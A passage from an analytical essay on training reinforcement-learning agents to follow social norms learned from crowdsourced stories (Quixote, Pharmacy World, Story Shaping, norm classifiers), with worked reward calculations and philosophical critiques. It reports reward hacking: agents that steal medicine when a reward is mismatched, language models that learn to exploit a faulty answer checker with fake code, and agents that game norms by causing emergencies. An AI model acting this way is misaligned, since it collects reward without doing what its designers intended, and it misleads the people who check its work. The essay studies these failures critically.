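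In *Ground-Compose-Reinforce* (2025), the software learns what each symbol means from a small set of recorded runs, then combines the symbols into larger tasks. Parac and Ardon point out that people have to label those runs by hand.

Parac and Ardon replace these human labels with labels from a vision-language model. They can define doubtful cases in the questions they give the model, for example by specifying that a partly open window doesn't count. On a simple grid, agents trained with the model's labels did as well as agents trained with perfect ones.

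The accuracy depends heavily on what the model has to see. Precision here is the share of "yes" answers that were correct:

| Question | Precision |
|---|---|
| Grid world, all questions together | 94.5% |
| Is the cube in the drawer? | 97.8% |
| Is the drawer unlocked? | 98.7% |
| Is the drawer open? | 56.3% |
| Is the window fully open? | 42.8% |

The window was fully open in 36% of the images, so a "yes" from the model was only slightly better than a guess. When the task was to close and lock both the drawer and the window, an agent that treated the labels as correct succeeded 16% of the time, compared with 97% for an agent with perfect labels.

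Keeping a probability for each stage of the task did not help on its own, and the agent succeeded only 13% of the time. The rate rose to 53% when the software also used knowledge about what has to happen first and which labels can be true together. For example, a drawer cannot be open while locked, so the software discounts a report that it is both. A similar rule might have helped the pharmacy agent, since a purchase without a request should be treated as suspect. The method also requires an error rate for each label, which Parac and Ardon estimate from runs with correct labels.

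None of their tasks includes a dishonest action that looks like an honest one. A current language model would very probably distinguish "buy" from "pick up" from the labels. Recognising from a camera image whether a customer has paid is harder, and the results for the window are a reason for some caution.

### Whether better matching ends the thefts

Better matching makes the failure rarer but doesn't eliminate it. One reason is that the agent chooses whichever action earns more, so a small matching mistake can change its behaviour completely. In the removal test, buying earned 21 more than stealing until one match was removed, and then stealing earned 1 more than buying. If a matcher had a 1% chance of missing each of the three critical events, agents in about 3% of the towns it prepared would still steal, and as reliably as the 2016 agents did.

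The second reason is that training reinforces behavior that is rewarded by mistake. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* by adding errors to a checker that rewarded language models for correct arithmetic answers. Random errors only slowed learning, but when the checker consistently accepted a certain kind of wrong answer, the models learned to produce that kind.

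In one version, the checker accepted answers that were merely close to the right one, roughly as a similarity threshold does. After about 50 training steps, it was accepting nearly every wrong answer, and the models stopped improving. In another version, it accepted any answer containing the word "python". The models began to write fake code with made-up results, and their accuracy fell almost to zero. Accuracy could collapse like this even if the checker seldom made the mistake at the start, so an error rate measured before training predicted the outcome poorly.

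Quixote's matching errors are consistent in this way because the software sets the matches before training. If it counts "pick up" as buying, it does so every time. An agent that starts by choosing 80% of its actions at random and practises 200,000 errands will almost certainly find the shortcut.

Missing rewards did less harm in the later studies than in Pharmacy World, where a missing reward for buying led straight to theft. Huang and colleagues found that missing rewards did less damage than false ones, and Egashira and colleagues found that consistently rejecting some correct answers only delayed learning. Learners in those studies still had other incentives to succeed. The game agents had the game's own goal to aim for, and a model whose correct answers were rejected in one format could still earn the reward by giving correct answers in another. Quixote's agent has only the event rewards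 to make paying worthwhile, so without the one for buying, it is left with stealing as the other way to get the drug.

This also suggests that a designer should focus on checking the matches for events that have a quicker, dishonest alternative. Only three of the 13 pharmacy events had one, and a person could check those matches in minutes. But to find them, the designer has to go through the agent's actions and ask how each could be misused, which is much of the work that the stories were supposed to save.

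## Moving to new tasks and to situations no story covers

The pharmacy agent learns that purchasing the drug brings more reward than picking it up at one stage of one errand in one town, not that people pay for things in general. If its owner sends it for groceries in the same town, it gets no reward for paying, because the reward is attached to the plot event "buy strong drugs", which isn't part of a grocery trip. Riedl acknowledged this limit in 2016, when he told Science Friday that the agents could "do one thing at a time" and mentioned catching an airplane and picking up groceries as further tasks, each with its own stories.

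### What has to be done again

A new task, a new town and a new society each undo different parts of the preparation:

| | New task, same town | Same task, new town | Same task, new society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories and plot graph | New | Unchanged | New |
| Simulation with labelled actions | Extended | New | Adjusted to local customs |
| Event matching | New | New | New |
| Base value of the reward | Check again | Check again | Check again |
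| Training | New | New | New |

The agent has to train again in every case, because each of its estimates applies to one combination of town state, tree node and action. If the pharmacy moves one street over, the estimates for walking there are wrong, and if the plot graph changes, the nodes stand for different things. An agent could perhaps relearn faster by starting from its old estimates, but none of the 2016 experiments tested this. Harrison and colleagues expect a designer to run Quixote once per environment, but because a plot graph covers a single task, the designer would have to run it once for each combination of task and environment.

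Collecting the stories is relatively cheap. Suppose a company wants a household robot to run 100 errands in each of ten countries. It needs 1,000 collections of stories, which would cost between $36,000 and $80,000 at Li's rates. Someone then has to correct the sentences, choose the thresholds, check the matches and find a base value that works. The larger expense is probably simulation. An agent that needs 200,000 attempts at one errand can't practise in a real shop, so the company has to build a simulated version of every errand. Each simulation needs a labelled action for everything that matters, including the dishonest shortcuts, because an agent can't learn to pay rather than shoplift if the simulation doesn't let it shoplift.

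People also combine errands, which Quixote handles badly. An agent that fetches medicine and groceries on the same trip would have to track its position in two trees at once, and two trees the size of the pharmacy's 827-node tree have 683,929 possible pairs of positions. If the agent finished one errand before starting the other, it might walk past the grocer's on its way home from the pharmacy and have to go back later.

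For some tasks, a new collection of stories wouldn't help at all. DARPA, the US defence research agency that helped to fund the work, describes Scheherazade as handling topics for which people generally agree on the main events.

Riedl told Science Friday that he wanted different versions of the agents for different parts of the world. Each version would need more than new storytellers. Li's software uses an English dictionary database to compare sentences, so stories in another language need either translation or other tools. Local customs may also require actions that the simulation lacks. For example, if customers in another country pay at a separate till and then take the receipt to the pharmacist, developers would have to add that till to the simulation.

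### A customer collapses

The 2016 experiments never put the agent in a situation outside its plot graph. A medical examination in Pharmacy World can fail at random, but Harrison and Riedl included the failure in the plot graph, along with events for what comes next. We therefore have to infer from the reward rule what the agent would do in a situation that no storyteller mentioned.

Suppose Pharmacy World had other customers, and one collapses while the agent stands at the counter with its money and prescription. The agent can call an ambulance, which takes one action, and then stay with the customer for five more actions. Both remaining plot events have a weight of 1, the base value is 10 and γ is 1.

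| | Carry on | Call an ambulance | Call and stay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help the customer | 0 | −1 | −6 |
| Request the drug | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Buy it | +10 | +10 | +10 |
| Go home | +10 | +10 | +10 |
| Total | 19 | 18 | 13 |

The agent carries on with its task. No plot event matches calling an ambulance, so the agent would lose 1 point for the call, as it would for a wasted step, and its total score doesn't depend on whether the customer survives.

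Raising the base value doesn't help, and with discounting it makes the problem worse, because a delay shrinks every later reward and larger rewards shrink by more. With γ at 0.9, carrying on is worth 16.1 points and calling first is worth 13.5, so the agent loses 2.6 points by calling. If the designer doubles the base value to make theft less attractive, the agent loses 4.3.

This agent has trained with collapsing customers and learned to ignore them. If the simulation never included a collapse, the outcome depends on how the designer describes the town to the agent. If the description leaves out other customers' health, the situation looks to the agent like an ordinary visit to the pharmacy, and it buys its drug. If the description includes the collapse, the agent is in a state it has never visited, and its table holds only the starting values the designer chose for that state. If those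 values are all equal, the agent chooses arbitrarily among its actions, which might include calling an ambulance or picking up the drug and leaving.

A mistake by the pharmacist causes a less noticeable failure. Suppose the agent pays for the strong drug and the pharmacist hands it the weak one. The agent has already received 10 points for the purchase and moved down the tree, where the next event is going home. Going straight home earns 10 more points. Pointing out the mistake and exchanging the drug first takes two extra actions, which reduces that gain to 8. Either drug completes the errand in Pharmacy World, so the agent goes home with the wrong medicine.

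### What makes the agent leave the story

Harrison and Riedl write that their reward function leaves the agent free to deviate from the plot graph "in extreme situations". The agent is free in that nothing forces it to follow the graph, but it deviates only when doing so earns more reward, regardless of how extreme the situation is for anyone else.

Sometimes the reward happens to favour the right action. If a customer collapses and the pharmacist refuses to serve anyone until somebody has called an ambulance, the agent will call one, because the call is now a step towards the purchase. It would learn this just as it learned to ask for the drug before paying. If the customer collapsed where the pharmacist couldn't see, the agent would continue shopping without calling an ambulance.

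The reward can also favor the wrong action. Suppose the pharmacist leaves the counter to look after the customer. The agent loses 1 point for each turn it waits, so buying the drug after t turns earns 19 − t. Taking the drug from the shelf and going home earns −2. The agent therefore waits if the pharmacist will be back within 20 turns, but steals the drug if the pharmacist will be away for 22 turns or more. Stealing here is a deviation from the plot graph in an extreme situation, but surely not the kind Harrison and Riedl intended.

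They did anticipate one such situation, an errand on which both examinations fail, and added the weak drug because of it. They changed the town and the plot graph rather than relying on the agent's freedom to deviate.

### Adding the missing story

Collecting more stories about buying medicine would not fix this, because they will hardly ever mention a customer collapsing, and Scheherazade would drop the few that did. A designer could add an ambulance call to the graph by hand, but event importance would give it almost no reward. If one storyteller in 100 has John call an ambulance, the event's weight is 0.01 and the call earns 0.1. The agent would make the call if it could do so on the spot, but it wouldn't take even one extra step to reach a telephone.

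The weight is low because it is the share of all stories that include an ambulance, and customers rarely collapse. A better weight would be the share of stories with a collapse in which somebody calls for help, because the agent needs to learn what people do when a customer collapses. That share might well be 1, in which case the call would earn 10. To estimate it, the researchers would have to ask for stories about collapses, so they would have to think of collapses in advance.

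They would also have to fit the new event into the tree. In a plot with eight events, a collapse can happen in any of the seven gaps between them, so one plot becomes eight, including the original. Adding a second kind of surprise, such as a lost wallet, raises the number to 71. A memory that ignored the order of events would grow more slowly, but no form of memory would include surprises that nobody thought of.

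### Story Shaping

In 2023, Peng and colleagues, including Riedl, published Story Shaping, a method that needs one story instead of dozens. They tested it in text games, in which the player reads a description of a place and types commands such as "go east".

The method first turns the story into a knowledge graph, a set of facts that each have a subject, a relation and an object. Software identifies the verb in each sentence, who performs the action and what it is done to, so "I drink coffee in the kitchen" becomes ⟨you, DRINK, coffee⟩ and ⟨you, in, kitchen⟩. The graph deliberately leaves out the order of events, and the agent has to discover by trial and error which must come first.

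While the agent plays, it builds another knowledge graph, this one of the game world. A language model reads the game's text and answers questions such as "Where am I?" and "What am I carrying?", and the answers become facts in the graph. Whenever an action adds new facts, the software counts how many of them also appear in the story's graph. If there are n, the story reward is

rˢ = n × ρ

where ρ is a positive number that the designer chooses. The total reward for the step is

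r′ = r + α × rˢ + β × rᵉ

Here r is the game's own score, rᵉ is a bonus for learning new facts of any kind, and α and β weight the two added rewards. The story reward in practice counts exact matches between the two graphs, although Peng and colleagues describe it as a measure of similarity.

Because r stays in the formula, the agent still has a goal when the story is useless, whereas Quixote's agent has only its event rewards. In Story Shaping, the agent isn't penalized for a fact that can never come true. It just never collects the reward for that fact.

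Peng and colleagues trained agents on three games about everyday tasks, both with and without a story. In *9:05*, a man wakes up and has to get to work. In another game the player buys clothes at a mall, and in the third the player gets medicine for an illness. Each agent played 20 test games. The last column shows how many points the agent earned for actions the game does not require, such as taking a shower before work.

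| Game | Agent | Games won | Average steps | "Commonsense" points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *9:05* | With story | 100% | 16.3 | 3.9 of 4 |
| | Without | 100% | 7.3 | 0.4 of 4 |
| Shopping | With story | 100% | 12.4 | 3.7 of 4 |
| | Without | 100% | 6.3 | 0.9 of 4 |
| Seeing a doctor | With story | 95% | 19.2 | 6.7 of 8 |
| | Without | 95% | 14.3 | 0.7 of 8 |

The medicine game closely resembles the pharmacy errand, although its description mentions no theft. A prescription was worth 2 of the 8 points, so the agent without a story got one in at most about a third of its games. It mostly bought the medicine without one. The agent with a story usually saw a doctor first, although this took longer and the game gave no credit for it in training.

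The name of the last column overstates what the scores measure. The story for *9:05* has the man eat a Pop-Tart and take a shower, and the agent earns points for doing those two things. In the mall, the story mentions a coupon and trying on the clothes, and the agent again earns points for exactly those two things. The scores therefore show that the agent did what its story described, but an agent with different and equally sensible habits would have scored nothing.

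Following the story also took longer. The agent won *9:05* in 16 steps instead of 7, which, with the discount factor of 0.9 that Peng and colleagues used, cuts the value of the game's 5 points at the start from roughly 2.3 to 0.9. The story's rewards had to be worth at least 1.4 to make up for that. The designer still has to balance story against speed, because with a weaker story reward the agent would have sent the man to work without washing.

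Human ratings give more independent evidence. Thirty people read pairs of game transcripts and chose the one that showed more common sense and knowledge of social norms. They preferred the agent with a story by 64% to 9% in *9:05*, 67% to 8% in the mall and 54% to 23% in the medicine game. The difference in the medicine game was not statistically significant. These percentages are consistent with as few as 11, 12 and 13 votes respectively, so the exact margins mean little. Votes were nearly even on which agent's actions were easier to understand, and people who chose the agent without a story said that its shorter route was easier to follow.

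In a fantasy game, Peng and colleagues also gave the agent stories about a thief, a thug, an adventurer and a "bum". Readers who saw two transcripts picked the one that matched a given character 58% to 73% of the time, and the wrong one 12% to 24% of the time. The thug scored highest. In the thug's story, he finds and hits a watchmaker who cheated him, and the watchmaker dies. Story Shaping rewards the agent for hitting the watchmaker in the same way as for taking a shower.

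### When a language model writes the story

Peng and colleagues also had ChatGPT write the stories. They gave it the opening description of a game and asked what the player would do before reaching the goal. The answers included things that the games lacked, such as a cup of coffee in *9:05* and a directory of shops in the mall. The agents still finished every test game, and readers preferred them to agents without a story by 71% to 14% in *9:05* and by 63% to 25% in the mall. (The results also list a thug with a ChatGPT story, preferred by 65% to 12%, although the paper's appendix explains that ChatGPT would not write one because of the violence. One of the two is presumably a mistake.)

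This removes most of the expense of collecting stories, since one paragraph replaces 60 to 80 accounts, and different people no longer have to agree on what happens in a restaurant. It also avoids the clustering and accidental exclusions that caused problems in the plot graphs. However, an ordinary plot graph can average out one teller's odd habits, while an agent that learns from a single story picks up all of them. Peng and colleagues didn't test Story Shaping against Quixote, so it isn't clear which would do better on the same task.

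Each task still needs its own story and its own training. The graph doesn't record order, so a story in which John pays and then leaves gives the same graph as one in which he leaves and then pays. The game's rules therefore have to enforce the order. The matching problem also remains in a new form, because the agent gets no reward for a purchase if the software describes it with a different verb from the one in the story's graph.

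This doesn't help the collapsed customer either. If the story doesn't mention a collapse, calling an ambulance adds no fact that matches the story's graph. The bonus for new facts might lead the agent to look at the customer, since the game would then describe something new, but the agent would have no reason to stay once the description gave no more new facts.

A language model could write a story about a collapsed customer in seconds, and the story would almost certainly include a call for help. But Story Shaping turns a story into a training reward, and the agent has to play the game many times before that reward changes its behavior, so a story written during the emergency would come too late to help.

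### A comic strip as a judge of actions

Some of the same researchers tried to avoid the work each new task required by separating norms from tasks. In *Learning Norms from Stories*, Frazier, Al Nahian and colleagues (2019) trained a classifier to sort descriptions of behaviour into normative (what society expects) and non-normative. Their examples came from *Goofus & Gallant*, a comic strip in an American children's magazine in which Gallant always behaves properly and Goofus never does, so every sentence comes with a label.

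The best version of the classifier correctly labeled 90.8% of unseen sentences from the comic and, without further training, 74.1% of sentences from *Plotto*, an old handbook of story plots. The published error rates imply that about three quarters of the *Plotto* sentences had the same label, so a program that always gave that label would have been about as accurate. The classifier could distinguish between the labels to some extent, but it transferred less well than the 74.1% figure suggests.

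Al Nahian, Frazier and colleagues (2021) then used this classifier to train agents in *Training Value-Aligned Reinforcement Learning Agents Using a Normative Prior*. In one of their text games, a superhero has to stop a bank robbery. The superhero can beat an informant and shoot the robber, or take longer by doing the informant a favour and persuading the robber to surrender. An agent trained only on the game's score favoured the quicker, violent route. Two agents whose score also depended on the classifier's output almost always took the slower one, although the comic has no bank robberies. This is the same kind of choice as between stealing and buying medicine, but nobody had to write a story about the task.

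Another game is closer to the case of the collapsed customer. A post office clerk earns points for stamping forms and can stop to help people, but each time it loses the chance to earn points for one form. The two agents that had behaved well as superheroes hardly helped anyone. For one of them, the software multiplied the game's reward for each action by the classifier's confidence that the action was normative. Taken literally, this formula gives zero reward for a good deed that the game doesn't reward, and so does the other agent's.

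A third agent helped far more often than the others, but earned only about 40% of the highest score. Its software used the classifier at every step to change how likely each action was, without changing the reward.

An agent of this kind might stop for a collapsed customer even without a story about one, if "call an ambulance" sounds like something Gallant would do. But the classifier scores only the sentence it is given, as Frazier and colleagues acknowledge. It would give that sentence the same score in a pharmacy where everyone was well, so the agent might call ambulances for no reason. The wording of the descriptions can also change how the agent behaves. Al Nahian and colleagues had paid workers describe each action in three ways, and with one set of descriptions the superhero mixed good and bad behaviour. On average, the classifier even rated descriptions of annoying one's teammates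 as more normative than not.

The approach still saves work, because a designer has to find labelled examples once per society instead of once per task. Frazier and colleagues note that their examples reflect American norms. An equivalent of *Goofus & Gallant* may be hard to find in other societies.

### Norms and rewards in 2025 and 2026

By 2025, researchers had handed parts of this work to language models. Al Nahian, Tasrin and colleagues (2025) released the comic as a dataset, *The Goofus & Gallant Story Corpus for Practical Value Alignment*, and wanted to label each action with the value it upholds or violates. They first asked 150 paid workers, who often chose different values for the same picture. They then had GPT-4o choose from a list of 27 values, and people checked its answers. Such labels could help an agent's designer see why the software classified an action as non-normative.

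Other researchers use a language model as the reward function itself. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (Blair, 2025) describes a system in which a language model talks with a user about examples of an agent's behaviour. A second model then uses the conversation to predict how that user would judge new behaviour. In studies with 30 participants, this was 9% to 12% more accurate than a version without the reflective conversation. The system needs new input for each individual rather than for each society. In *Patronus*, Sagar objects to reducing morality to a single number and scores actions in text games on five dimensions, including care and fairness.

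These systems could respond to events that no storyteller described, such as a customer collapsing, because the language model was trained on text about such events even if the designer never thought of them. But judgements made from text may not stay reliable over a long errand when an agent practises against them for thousands of attempts. In experiments that added errors to a checker of arithmetic answers, the models learned to produce whatever the checker wrongly accepted.

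A more traditional approach is to write the norms down. In *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, a doctoral thesis at the University of Luxembourg, Alcaraz (2026) compares the learning agent to Pinocchio, who does anything that brings a reward. The agent's Jiminy Cricket is a set of software advisors that represent interested parties. For each norm, the advisors supply reasons for and against applying it in the current situation, and a reasoning program works out which reasons prevail. The agent then learns its task by reinforcement learning under this supervision.

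One of the thesis's example norms forbids stopping on the road. An advisor might argue that an injured pedestrian suspends the ban, so the agent could stop without breaking a norm. Quixote has nothing comparable, because its plot graph records what happens on an errand without any reasons that could outweigh one another. A norm about helping people in danger, written once, could apply on every errand, but the software would have to recognise that a person is in danger. Alcaraz acknowledges that designers often have to write norms by hand, and that finding every reason to suspend one may be even harder. He therefore proposes an algorithm that extracts such reasons from data.

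He also warns that an agent may learn to game the norms. He calls this norm avoidance and likens it to reward hacking, where an agent collects reward without doing what the designer intended. His tests include cases in which the agent itself brings about the condition that suspends a norm. In the pharmacy, a designer might reasonably allow an agent to take medicine without paying in an emergency. If the agent could cause an emergency faster than it could fetch money from the bank, it would have a reason to cause one.

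## Judging whether the agent has learned values or typical behaviour

Riedl and Harrison hypothesised that a machine could learn a culture's tacit values from its stories. The agent pays for its medicine, as their hypothesis predicts, but it would do the same if it had learned only the usual sequence of steps. Finding out which it learned requires a definition of each possibility and a situation in which they lead to different behaviour.

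### Habit, preference and rule

A habit is a tendency to take a certain action in a certain situation. An agent that pays out of habit does so because it is at the counter, as someone might lock the front door without thinking about burglars. Putting the agent back in the familiar situation and watching what it does is enough to show a habit.

A preference is a ranking of outcomes that holds when circumstances change. An agent that prefers buying medicine to stealing it will look for another way to pay if the usual one fails, and will give up something else, such as time, to do so. One could test this by closing the bank after training and putting a cash machine in the clinic. An agent with the preference would still get money and pay for the medicine.

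A rule covers cases the agent has never encountered. "Don't take goods from a shop without paying" applies to bread as well as medicine, but it doesn't forbid taking a free sample. To test whether the agent has learned this rule, we can put it in a bakery, without giving it any stories about bakeries, and place a tray of free samples next to the loaves. If it has learned the rule, it will pay for the loaf and take the sample.

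The agent from Pharmacy World clearly has the habit of paying, but the evidence that it prefers to pay is mixed. It paid after every outcome of the medical examinations, even when both failed and it had to settle for the weak drug, but it had practised each of these cases many times. The 2016 papers describe no change to the town after training, and the agent's table would hold no useful estimates for a changed town. The reward function does contain something like a preference, because a new agent trained in the town with the cash machine would pay again if someone matched "withdraw money" to the machine. In the earlier example at the counter, the agent would accept up to 20 unrewarded steps to pay, but no more. Most human preferences have limits too, but this limit depends on the base value that the designer chose, not on the pharmacist's loss.

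The removal test, in which agents stole after losing the reward for a purchase, is evidence about whether they had learned a rule about paying. The test is fair even though agents could not learn from the missing reward, because the researchers removed only one event at a time. When "buy strong drugs" was missing, the agent could still earn a reward for withdrawing money, and the tree still contained the purchase of the weak drug. An agent with a rule about paying would have applied it to the strong drug too, but this agent stole.

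Among related systems, the superhero agents that Al Nahian and colleagues trained with a classifier came closer to having a rule, since they applied norms from a comic strip to a bank robbery. But they did this unreliably, as the unhelpful post office clerks in the same study show.

### The case for values

Riedl said on Science Friday that authors can't help putting their own values into the actions of their protagonists. On this view, a teller who leaves out theft does so because they disapprove of it. He described protagonists as models of what a society sees as its best parts, while antagonists do the opposite and get what they deserve. A machine should therefore be able, in theory, to learn that certain behaviour ends badly. Georgia Tech similarly described Quixote as a system that earns a reward for acting like the protagonist "instead of randomly or like the antagonist". Riedl also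 takes the themes that recur most often to be the values that a culture cherishes.

Harrison similarly told WABE that stories contain a lot of information about the values people find important. According to Discover, Riedl compares robots to children, for whom stories are "proxy experiences", and hopes stories can quickly give a robot a grasp of social conventions that people feel comfortable with.

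Riedl made smaller claims for the system that existed in 2016. He called it a primitive first step for robots with a limited purpose, and in his position paper he presents the technique as a proof of concept that machines may be able to absorb a culture from stories.

Tellers who say nothing about theft may disapprove of it, but people also leave out what rarely happens and what is too obvious to mention. If a teller who condemns theft and one who only finds it unusual are both 99% likely to leave it out, the omission gives no information about which of them wrote the story. Riedl writes that crowdsourcing is a way to collect *typical* stories, which suggests that rarity explains much of the silence. A better test of his claim would use something that people often do but still disapprove of, such as driving a little over the speed limit. If accounts of the drive to work left out the speeding,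 disapproval would be the likely reason.

The claim about protagonists doesn't match the reward rule. A plot graph doesn't mark characters as heroes or villains, and any event that advances the plot earns a reward, whoever carries it out. When the police arrest John in a typical robbery story, a reader takes the arrest as a sign that he did wrong, but in Quixote it is another plot event with a positive reward. Punishment was supposed to teach the machine that crime ends badly, but it instead increases the reward for completing the story of the crime.

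Riedl's position paper contains an argument against relying on repetition. He observes that stories interesting enough to tell are outliers, and that a news report about a bank robbery covers only what made that robbery unusual. A machine that counted events in published fiction would presumably find more murders than people waiting patiently in line. Riedl could answer that fictional murderers usually get caught, so the recurring theme is that murder ends badly. That may be right, but to find that theme a machine would have to understand the moral judgments in a story, and Quixote only counts events.

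### Frequency and approval

Event importance measures only how often tellers mention an event, not what anyone thinks of it. In this invented example, 100 people describe a trip to the pharmacy, and a separate survey asks what people think of each act. The base value is 10.

| What John does | Tellers who mention it | People who approve | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pays for the drug | 95 | 99% | +9.5 |
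| Parks in a disabled bay "for a minute" | 40 | 3% | +4 |
| Gives up his place in line to someone in pain | 2 | 98% | −1 |
| Takes the drug without paying | 0 | 1% | −1 |

The kindness earns the same reward as the theft, because two mentions are too few to keep it in the plot graph. Reward matches approval for paying and stealing, but not for the parking or the place in line. Pharmacy World offers only the choice between paying and stealing, so an agent that had learned what is common would behave the same there as one that had learned what is right.

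Common practice can be wrong, as slavery was in societies that accepted it. Conduct can also be right but rare, as when an employee reports a fraud that everyone else in the office ignores. The Christian Science Monitor's *Worried about amoral robots* raised this problem in its 2016 coverage of Quixote, noting that human heroes sometimes do the right thing by breaking all the rules. Frazier and colleagues similarly warn that behaviour outside the norm may still have value.

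In 1990, long before Quixote, the social psychologist Robert Cialdini and colleagues distinguished descriptive norms, which concern what most people do, from injunctive norms, which concern what most people approve of. Their experiments on littering showed that the two can influence people's behaviour in different directions. In *The Grammar of Society*, a book from the mid-2000s, the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri defines a social norm more strictly, as one that people follow on condition that they believe enough others follow it and enough others think they ought to. Counting story events provides some evidence of what others do but very little of what they expect.

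In 2017, Adam Bear and Joshua Knobe asked people how much of various activities was normal, such as how many hours of television in a day. The answers tended to fall between what people thought was average and what they thought was ideal, so the everyday idea of "normal" seems to mix the two.

This helps Riedl to some extent. If tellers describe a normal trip to the pharmacy, and their sense of normal leans towards the ideal, then their stories reflect what people approve of more than security footage would. But the software can't separate what people do from what they approve of. Suppose that 60% of tellers have John thank the pharmacist. It could be that 60% of customers do so and 60% of people think they should, or that 30% do so and 90% think they should. Both pairs average 60%, and the plot graph stores only that figure.

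Cialdini's and Bicchieri's works predate Quixote, and Bear and Knobe studied how people judge what is normal, so none of the three is about Quixote. *Machine Learning Approaches for Principle Prediction in Naturally Occurring Stories* (2022), a later paper on learning from stories, cites both Bicchieri's book and the 2016 papers. Research on norms in software also distinguishes these concepts. Ajmeri, De Vos and colleagues treat norms as outside pressures to meet mutual expectations, and look for ways to detect when a group's norms no longer match its members' values.

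### The robber

The same procedure trained characters in Robbery World, a simulated bank robbery, to carry out a robbery as people expect. If honest behaviour in the pharmacy showed that the method teaches people's values, then a successful robbery would show that people value armed robbery. Nobody believes that, so matching its stories isn't enough to show that a trained agent has learned values.

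The tellers described a robbery because the researchers had asked them to, and none of them recommended one. The moral judgement therefore lies outside the stories, with whoever decided that fetching medicine was a good errand for a robot and that robbing a bank was a good plot for a game. Quixote would process either set of stories in the same way.

The reward rule would not teach the agent to disapprove of robbery, even if, as the defender might also say, robbery stories express disapproval by showing the victim suffer. Boyang Li's robbery graph includes the event "Sally cries", but Robbery World has no action for crying, so Quixote would delete the event. If the simulation had such an action, the rule would reward the agent when Sally cries, because the event advances the plot.

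One objection weakens the counterexample. A single policy controls all the characters, so the trained system resembles a director, who can stage a robbery without endorsing it. Harrison and colleagues say that their stories define a space of "believable behaviors", which is a reasonable goal for a game. The counterexample doesn't count against the method as a way of making characters believable, only against treating believable behaviour as evidence of values. The reward rule would work the same way, though, for a robot that controlled only the robber.

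### Values can't simply be read off behaviour

Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2018) make a more general objection in *Mimetic vs Anchored Value Alignment in Artificial Intelligence*. They start from the principle that no valid argument leads from purely factual premises to a conclusion about what someone ought to do. Philosophers call violating this principle the naturalistic fallacy. An argument from "few people tell the truth" to "not telling the truth is ethical" commits this fallacy, even if the conclusion happens to be true.

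In the pharmacy example, the faulty argument is that the agent ought to pay because 95 of 100 tellers have John pay. The conclusion is right, but the same reasoning would justify parking in the disabled bay if enough tellers mentioned it.

Kim and colleagues accept that adding a premise such as "machines ought to have our values" would make the argument valid, but they reject the premise. Research suggests that most people cheat a little, and a machine that copied them would cheat too. Kim and colleagues also call the premise self-defeating, because people don't want to have all the values they observe in others.

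They therefore distinguish mimetic alignment, which imitates human behaviour or opinions, from anchored alignment, which ties a machine to values that are worthwhile in themselves, such as honesty or fairness. A mimetic machine would be as honest as the average person, while an anchored one would always be honest except in well-known cases such as lying to a would-be murderer. Quixote is mimetic by this definition, at least when its stories come from the public.

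The 2018 paper mentions Riedl and Harrison in one sentence, among researchers who favour inverse reinforcement learning. This is inaccurate, since Harrison and Riedl expressly distinguish their method from it. But the objection doesn't depend on that label, because it applies to any method that treats a fact about people as a standard for machines. *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (Kim, Donaldson and Hooker, 2019) develops the argument without citing Quixote.

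The later paper also explains how observation and principle could work together. Suppose I steal a watch from a shop because I want it and can get away with it. Under what Kim and colleagues call the generalization principle, I have to ask whether I could still get away with it if everyone with the same reasons did the same. Let C₁(a) mean that agent a wants an item on display, C₂(a) that a can get away with stealing it, and A(a) that a steals it. The theft passes only if

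◇ₐ P( ∀x (C₁(x) ∧ C₂(x) ⇒ₓ A(x)) ∧ C₁(a) ∧ C₂(a) ∧ A(a) )

Here P means "it is physically possible that", ◇ₐ means "a can rationally believe that", and the arrow means that x takes the conditions to justify the act. The theft fails the test because, if everyone stole under these conditions, shops would install better security and C₂(a) would be false.

The principle comes from ethics, but whether shops would react this way is a factual question that one could ask shop owners. Stories might also supply such facts. Pharmacy World could not, because theft has no apparent consequences there, even if everyone steals forever. An agent that took the simulation for reality would therefore find that theft satisfies the principle.

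The principle would be hard to build into Quixote because it evaluates an agent's reasons for acting, and a table of Q-values contains no reasons. Kim and colleagues also describe their principles as necessary conditions that may not be sufficient together, so passing them all wouldn't prove an act right. Their objection concerns justification, which I think an agent may not need to behave well. They discuss a robotic wheelchair that learned to keep to the right by watching pedestrians. It behaved well, though it might not in the jostling crowds of New York.

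### Reasons, norms and what might have been

Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017), in *Value Alignment or Misalignment*, criticise inverse reinforcement learning. They cite Riedl and Harrison once, in passing, as an example of training on richer material. Their main point is that people judge an action partly by what the agent intended, what reasons it had, which norms applied, and what it would have done in other circumstances.

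In one of their examples, a machine might correctly connect the phrase "standing in line" with the behaviour, but a person who asks what it is doing could want to know how it learned to queue, what it is queuing for, or how queues work. Quixote's agent could not answer any of these questions from its table. People can also follow the same norm in different ways. One person who sees someone in pain calls a nurse, and another rushes over to hold the sufferer's hand. A plot graph would represent these as separate events, with nothing to show that both are ways of helping.

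Arnold and colleagues also worry about agents learning from bad examples. In their simulated shop, a trinket costs $30 and is worth $60 to the agent. A thief who gets caught loses 100 points. If we ignore a tiny penalty for each step, buying earns 60 − 30 = 30 points and stealing earns 60 − 100p, where p is the chance of getting caught. Stealing therefore earns more than buying whenever p is below 0.3, and in that case a second agent that learned by watching the first would learn to shoplift.

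This objection is weaker against stories than against observed behaviour. A shoplifter asked to describe buying a trinket would probably describe paying for it, so people's stories can set a better example than their behaviour. The objection about reasons applies more fully to Quixote, because its storytellers rarely get to explain why characters act as they do.

The same group has tried learning norms directly. In *Norms, Rewards, and the Intentional Stance*, Kasenberg, Arnold and Scheutz compare inverse reinforcement learning with a system that infers norms from behaviour. They explain how norm inference can work even when the observed agent acts strictly on a reward function. An observer of the pharmacy agent might therefore infer the norm "pay before leaving" and find it useful for predicting what the agent does next. But as the removal test shows, this wouldn't mean that the agent had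 such a rule.

### Chosen stories and narrow errands

One reply to these objections is that the stories already have people's approval. The researchers choose the errand, write the instructions and reject unsuitable stories, and the tellers describe behaviour they are willing to submit under their worker accounts. Pharmacy World is an extreme case, because the researchers drew the plot graph themselves and included only conduct they considered acceptable.

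I think this reply succeeds for that experiment, but it changes what the stories are for. Kim and colleagues argue that, in machine learning generally, if trainers keep bad behaviour out of the examples, the machine's ethics come from the trainers' principles and not from observed human values. They consider this reasonable as long as the trainers state and justify those principles. Stories would then be a convenient way for designers to express a judgement they had already made. The reply also conflicts with Riedl's larger plan, since he told Science Friday that he didn't want to pick the stories by hand.

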